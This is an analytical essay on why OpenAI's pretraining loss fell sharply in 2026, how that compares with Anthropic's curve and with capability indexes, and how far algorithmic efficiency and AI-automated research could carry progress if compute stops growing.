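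More compute is just as plausible an explanation for the sudden break. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected training compute to keep growing at its recent pace until 2026, when AI companies would complete their first one-gigawatt data center campuses, including OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas. The timing fits, but steady growth in compute wouldn't produce a sudden break unless OpenAI had used a much smaller share of its growing compute for pretraining before 2026 than it did afterwards.

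The forum commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so it had both unused research and unused compute. Around March 2026 it finished a model internally named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. By outside estimates, the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one more large run, or for several that overlapped.

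gw calls this the null hypothesis, the explanation that others have to beat, and criticizes METR for leaving it out. It is the best of the explanations so far, because it accounts for the flat years as well as the steep fall and doesn't require a new kind of invention. It also changes how to interpret the rate of 0.156 a year. If recipes improved gradually over two years and OpenAI applied the improvements all at once, the steep line shows how fast OpenAI caught up, and not how fast it was making discoveries.

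If the backlog explanation is right, the loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the old research and spare compute. But the next few models may not be a clean test. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026. A pause could also slow the fall.

Help from AI agents is a more dramatic possibility, since better agents could speed up the research that produces better agents. The evidence for it is hard to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a different company, Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. nostalgebraist doubts that agents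 explain even Anthropic's recent speedup in capability.

The timing is another problem for this explanation. A base model that appeared in February or March 2026 depended mostly on research from 2025 and earlier, when agents were less capable. Agents may have contributed more to the later models, but they are unlikely to have started the fall.

### Whether the test itself changed

OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer divided the test code into 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per token would be equivalent to 0.859 with the old tokenizer, and the chart would hide a real improvement of about 0.05 over GPT-4 during the flat years. To create the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 in 2026, a new tokenizer would have to divide the same code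 into 18 percent more tokens. That seems unlikely, since OpenAI's earlier change was to a larger vocabulary, which normally means fewer tokens. A tokenizer change could therefore make the break look sharper than it was, but it probably isn't the main cause.

Changes in the training data are a more serious concern. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, partly because newer models train with more emphasis on code, which is what OpenAI tests them on. A model could then improve a lot on this test and much less on other text. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes the Dwarkesh Podcast's experiments with old and new text collections. Because the training data varied, Patel and Han judged that the loss on a fixed dataset would be misleading, and used benchmarks instead.

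Ivanov provides the best evidence against Ord's objection. Ivanov measured the losses of the base versions of 19 open models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected the losses for the models' tokenizers. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and the estimated relationship between loss and capability was about the same whichever set Ivanov used. A general emphasis on code therefore doesn't seem to make losses on code useless as a measure of progress.

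Ivanov's result is less reassuring about OpenAI's test. Each of the three collections combined three datasets, and losses on individual datasets were not always so closely correlated. OpenAI uses code from a single company and acknowledges that the test set is small. A small set gives more weight to the few tokens to which a model assigns almost no probability. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. Even if it is otherwise extremely capable, its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z.

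Still, a 16 percent fall in loss, from 0.91 to 0.76, is large for an artifact. In Magic's tests, Nemotron's loss on mathematical solutions was 9 percent lower than V4 Pro's, although the two were almost equal on code. Differences in data could plausibly explain much of OpenAI's fall, but probably not all of it. The models with the lowest losses also achieved breakthroughs in mathematics, which would be surprising if they had only become better at predicting OpenAI's code. But those models also benefited from later training and long reasoning, which weakens this evidence.

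### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026, in response to Pachocki's. Anthropic uses loss in its research, for example to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Like OpenAI, it measures the loss on its own code.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses are on different scales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's code, which corresponds to a typical probability of 76 percent for the correct token. GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904 on OpenAI's code, which corresponds to 40 percent. Yet the two models score 130 and 127 on Anthropic's capability index, so most of the difference in loss must come from the tests. Anthropic's code may be more repetitive, or its tokenizer may divide code into shorter, more predictable pieces.

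Comparing how fast the losses fell doesn't work either, because the floors differ. A fall of 0.03 from GPT-4o's level would remove 7 percent of the reducible loss if the floor on OpenAI's code is 0.5. The same fall from 0.279 would remove a third of it if the floor on Anthropic's code is 0.19. To compare the companies, someone would have to run both sets of models on the same new text and measure the loss per byte. Kaplan proposes evaluators who work inside the companies as an outside check, and they could run this test without publishing it.

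The timing of each curve is still informative. METR added an update to its analysis after Kaplan's article, which Techkoll summarizes. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

The lack of an equally clear break at Anthropic supports what gw's explanation implies, that much of OpenAI's sharp break has causes specific to OpenAI. If AI agents or a widely shared discovery were the main cause, Anthropic would probably show a similar break, unless it adopted them more gradually. Anthropic did have a milder speedup, so something that affected both companies, such as new chips or better data, may also have contributed.

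### Why capability did not break at the same time

According to METR, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a break in its trend in 2026. Benchmark scores should have accelerated if base models suddenly improved much faster that year.

By the rough conversion from the reasoning models, ten times the effective compute adds about 9 points on Epoch AI's index. A 19-fold gain would then add about 12 points, as much as OpenAI's main models had recently been gaining per year from all sources combined. For the trend to stay the same, either the other sources of progress would have had to slow down a great deal, or a lower loss on OpenAI's code must add fewer points than the conversion implies.

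In a research note of 5 December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested a version of the first possibility. Models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, such as those in a long chain of reasoning. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even if the base model's loss hardly changes, and both capability indexes allow models to use output tokens flexibly. OpenAI's progress has come from both better base models and better use of output tokens, in proportions that have changed over time.

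Suppose capability rises by 12 points in each of two years. In the first year, 10 points come from better use of tokens and 2 from a better base model. In the second, the split is 3 and 9. The loss falls much faster in the second year, but the capability trend is a straight line and doesn't show the break.

The history before 2026 fits this explanation. Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and OpenAI's loss was flat in those years.

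For 2026, the explanation is only a hypothesis. METR describes its notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports. The explanation also requires a coincidence, since gains from better use of tokens must have slowed at about the time that pretraining sped up. A company might cause both changes by moving researchers and chips from work on token use to pretraining, but METR's indexes can't show whether OpenAI did. Testing the same models with a fixed, small number of output tokens would be more informative. If the base models improved much faster in 2026, those scores should rise faster too, even though the usual ones don't. If they also rise at the old pace, the fall in loss on OpenAI's code probably overstates how much its base models improved.

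## How far efficiency can go if compute stops growing

Shortages of chips or electricity, falling investment or new regulation could all stop the growth of training compute. Nobody has observed how fast training recipes improve without that growth, because compute grew throughout the years for which researchers have data. Excluding the past progress that needed larger runs leaves a historical rate of anywhere from threefold a year to about 9 percent a year, depending on how much is excluded. AI systems that do much of the research themselves could also change the rate.

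### Multiplying the growth rates

Forecasters usually treat compute and efficiency as separate factors and multiply them. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses three rates from the past decade. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which the report rounds down to ten. Ten more years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

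A forecaster can use the same arithmetic with one factor removed, as Genewein and colleagues do with investment. Better hardware and algorithms alone would still cut the cost of a fixed AI workload to a quarter or less every year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If physical compute stopped growing, the forecaster would have to remove the hardware factor too, leaving only better algorithms.

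| What keeps growing | Yearly factor | Effective compute after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, hardware and efficiency | 11.25 | 180,000 times |
| Hardware and efficiency | 4.5 | 1,800 times |
| Efficiency, at its old rate | 3 | 243 times |
| Only the part of efficiency that doesn't depend on scale | 1.09 | 1.5 times |

The third row assumes that efficiency gains are independent of compute, so they would continue even if compute stopped growing completely. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency supplies 45 percent of the growth in the first row. Without the other two factors, reaching any given level of effective compute would therefore take 2.2 times as long.

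The last row assumes that every gain that depended on scale disappears. It is based on the 3,360-fold efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed for 2012 to 2023. Without the changes whose advantage grows with compute, the gain over those 11 years is 2.6-fold, or about 9 percent a year. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

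### Why neither rate is a forecast

The 9 percent figure is too low if compute freezes at today's level. An invention whose advantage depends on scale still helps a developer whose compute is constant, but its advantage stops growing. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, a developer with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP per run since 2012 would have gained the full factor of 3,360 from the same inventions, or 2.1-fold a year. With 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain would have been about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year, which is slower than the progress in hardware.

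So the rate of efficiency improvement at constant compute depends on how much compute the developer has. The 9 percent figure applies if nobody finds another invention like the Transformer, and it excludes gains from better data and from anything invented after 2023.

The threefold rate may be too high for a world where compute stops growing. Part of it may reflect old inventions that became more valuable as training runs grew. Research effort was also growing quickly. OpenAI's staff has multiplied by about 2.3 a year since late 2022, according to figures Tadepalli cites, and a company that can't get more chips may not keep hiring at that pace.

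Forecasters also disagree about where past progress came from. Genewein and colleagues attribute it largely to many small changes that add up, whereas Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of it to the Transformer. A steady yearly rate would be a reasonable forecast if progress comes from many small changes, but a poor one if most of the gain comes from rare changes of architecture, because ten years at constant compute could then bring one enormous jump or almost nothing.

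Benchmark scores also give an idea of how much a compute freeze might slow progress. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, the progress that all developers shared would have raised the best MMLU-Pro score from 30 to about 46 percent with no increase in compute. The actual best score reached 85 percent. They expect progress at the frontier to slow significantly if compute growth does. But their data exclude reasoning models, so the result probably overstates how much a freeze would limit progress.

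### Compute for experiments

Developers also need compute to find better recipes, because they have to train models to test their ideas. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could therefore keep developers from discovering techniques that look useless in small runs.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett estimated how much compute went into developing each of 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, although the compute requirements of the more demanding innovations doubled every year.

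This is good evidence that a freeze would not stop research, since companies would keep far more than eight chips. The Muon optimizer, for example, came out of a contest on exactly that hardware. But half of the innovations need not account for half of the gains, because a list like this counts a small change to one component the same as a new architecture. The compute used on a successful idea also excludes the compute other researchers used on ideas that failed, and the larger runs in which developers later checked that the successful one still worked.

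Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether more research labor can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for research output is

output = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where L is labor and K is compute, both set to 1 at the start. The equal weights are an assumption made for this example. With K held at 1, more labor has these effects:

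| Elasticity σ | Output with twice the labor | Output with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 35 |
| 0.61 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2.58, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. At 0.61, adding researchers alone can never triple output. At zero, adding researchers without more chips doesn't increase output at all.

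Whitfill and Wu's two estimates are near opposite ends of this table. As Tadepalli reports them, the elasticity is 2.58 if the input is all research compute, and −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, if the input is experiments at the scale of the largest models. The two inputs can grow at very different rates. If a company's research compute and largest training run both grow a hundredfold, it can run no more full-scale experiments than before.

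The right estimate depends on how much developers can learn from small runs. Small runs were informative for Muon, an optimizer that kept its advantage as models grew, so the higher estimate seems more appropriate for inventions like it. The estimate near zero is better for an invention whose benefits appear only at full scale.

### When AI supplies the research labor

AI systems can now do some of the research, so a more efficient model supplies more research labor from the same chips. Tadepalli models what happens when the number of human researchers and the compute for running AI are both fixed. If AI progress still keeps accelerating, Tadepalli calls this a software-driven intelligence explosion.

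The central equation is

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β),

where A is the level of AI technology, R the research output and δ a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. β represents ideas getting harder to find, so that a given percentage improvement takes more research at higher levels of A.

Better technology feeds back into research by increasing AI's *capability*, which here means the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. It also increases AI's *efficiency*, the amount of work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. Tadepalli proves that the acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough.

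Efficiency alone is not enough because people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. Tadepalli assumes that research tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. Under that assumption, if AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited compute can't raise research output above about six times what people could achieve alone, and the limit rises to about 370 times if AI can do 90 percent.

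If compute stops growing, making AI more capable isn't enough to keep increasing research labor. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI equivalent to another 1,000. Even if the AI learns to do almost every task, total research labor can't exceed the equivalent of 2,000 people unless the AI needs less compute for each task.

Each condition is a ratio that has to exceed one. For efficiency, the ratio is

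efficiency returns = yearly growth in efficiency / yearly growth in research effort,

with both growth rates in natural logarithms. Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year (0.92 in logarithms) while research staff multiplies by 2.4 (0.86), so the ratio is 1.07. Each doubling of all research done so far then makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. That is barely more than the doubling of labor needed to keep the process going, and a 6 percent cut in the ratio would end the acceleration.

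If research effort stops growing and AI doesn't help, the same returns imply a sharp slowdown, because each doubling of cumulative research takes longer than the one before. If researchers never duplicate work, efficiency would rise about sixfold in the first five years and elevenfold in ten, compared with 100-fold and 10,000-fold at the old rate. With heavy duplication (a λ of 0.5), it would rise about 12-fold and 35-fold. This is another reason not to extend the threefold rate into a period of constant inputs, unless AI takes over enough of the work.

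The capability estimate uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the distribution of task lengths, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. If people do half of the work today, one doubling leaves them with 20 percent of the total and the next with 8 percent. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more training compute. The resulting ratio is 3.45, well above one.

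All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from plausible ranges.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, and progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 95 percent interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of the simulations.

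### Where the efficiency estimate comes from

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. Tadepalli averages four estimates of this rate, giving half the weight to the one based on the falling price of answering graduate-level science questions and splitting the rest equally among the other three. Dividing each estimate by the same growth in research staff gives very different results.

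| Estimate | Yearly factor | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Price of answering science questions | 3.2 | 1.36 |
| Pretraining compute for a fixed perplexity | 2.7 | 1.15 |
| Training compute for image classification | 2.5 | 1.07 |
| Scale-independent part of Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction | 1.09 | 0.10 |

Dropping the last estimate would raise the average result from 1.07 to 1.26. This would be defensible because the estimate excludes all the benefit of inventions like the Transformer, even the benefit at constant compute. Tadepalli took the estimate from the first version of the Gundlach study. The revised version halved the total gain but left this part at about 2.6.

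The other three estimates are biased in the opposite direction because they come from years when compute was growing. Only the first measures the cost of running a model, which determines how much research labor a fixed stock of chips can supply.

Scale dependence would also lower the estimate for capability. The 46 percent share for software assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.6 a year independently of compute. In the extreme case where the true factor is 1.09, the share would fall to about 6 percent and the capability returns would fall from 3.45 to about 0.4. A mistake about scale dependence would therefore make both conditions look easier to meet than they are. Tadepalli's simulations do not allow for this because they draw the inputs independently.

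The capability estimate also has a weakness, because Tadepalli fitted the distribution of long tasks to only 15 tasks with measured times above four hours. Including tasks as short as one hour lowers the estimated returns from 3.45 to about 1.4, which still meets the condition.

### Training and experiments in the model

Tadepalli's model includes the compute used to run AI researchers, but not the compute needed to train new models or run experiments. Tadepalli calls experiment compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The 49 percent therefore applies only to whether AI labor could replace human labor quickly enough if experiments and training never held the research back, which is a narrower question than whether AI progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

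Including experiments also lowers the historical estimate of efficiency returns. If about two thirds of research spending goes to compute, and spending on compute grows 3.7-fold a year, the logarithm of research inputs has grown by 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. Because the same progress then took a much larger increase in effort, the estimated returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80, below the threshold. Tadepalli uses 1.15 as the upper end of the range for growth in research effort, so the simulations include this case but give it little weight.

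A real company would also have to divide its chips between running AI researchers, testing their ideas and training the improved model. Running more researchers would leave fewer chips for the other two. If Whitfill and Wu's estimate near zero is right, a company with a fixed stock of chips could run millions of AI researchers and make progress hardly any faster.

Two other omissions could make an explosion more likely. Tadepalli treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as an efficiency gain. Such AI might learn much more from each experiment, which would matter most when experiments are scarce. In the model, AI also never automates research completely, although some experts expect it to nearly do so within a few years. Still, leaving out experiments seems more serious if compute stops growing, because there is historical evidence of how much experiments matter,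 but none yet of AI with research judgment far better than people's.

### What the companies report

The most optimistic prospect comes from OpenAI's Pachocki, who wrote in November 2026 that AI could conceivably produce an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, similar to the recent one in mathematics, as overfeed.news reports. But advances in pretraining are harder to verify than those in mathematics. A computer can check a proof with little compute, while a developer has to train models to test a new recipe, and the benefits of some recipes appear only in expensive runs.

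The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain found in 2026 doesn't show how much AI-driven research contributed.

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Even if he is right, the gain is in labor, and doubling labor in the example with fixed compute raises research output by 40 or 50 percent at the higher elasticities and not at all at an elasticity of zero.

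Google DeepMind's evidence is more direct because it concerns the pace of progress rather than the amount of code. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organizational investment.

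The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much weaker claim than saying that progress can sustain itself without more people or chips.

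Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may do a great deal of useful work and still only keep progress at its old pace. The situation may also have changed between October and late November, but a faster release schedule is weak evidence of that, because a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October report is better evidence because it rests on a measured trend. But the company's compute was still growing during that period, so the trend can't show what AI researchers would achieve with a fixed number of chips.
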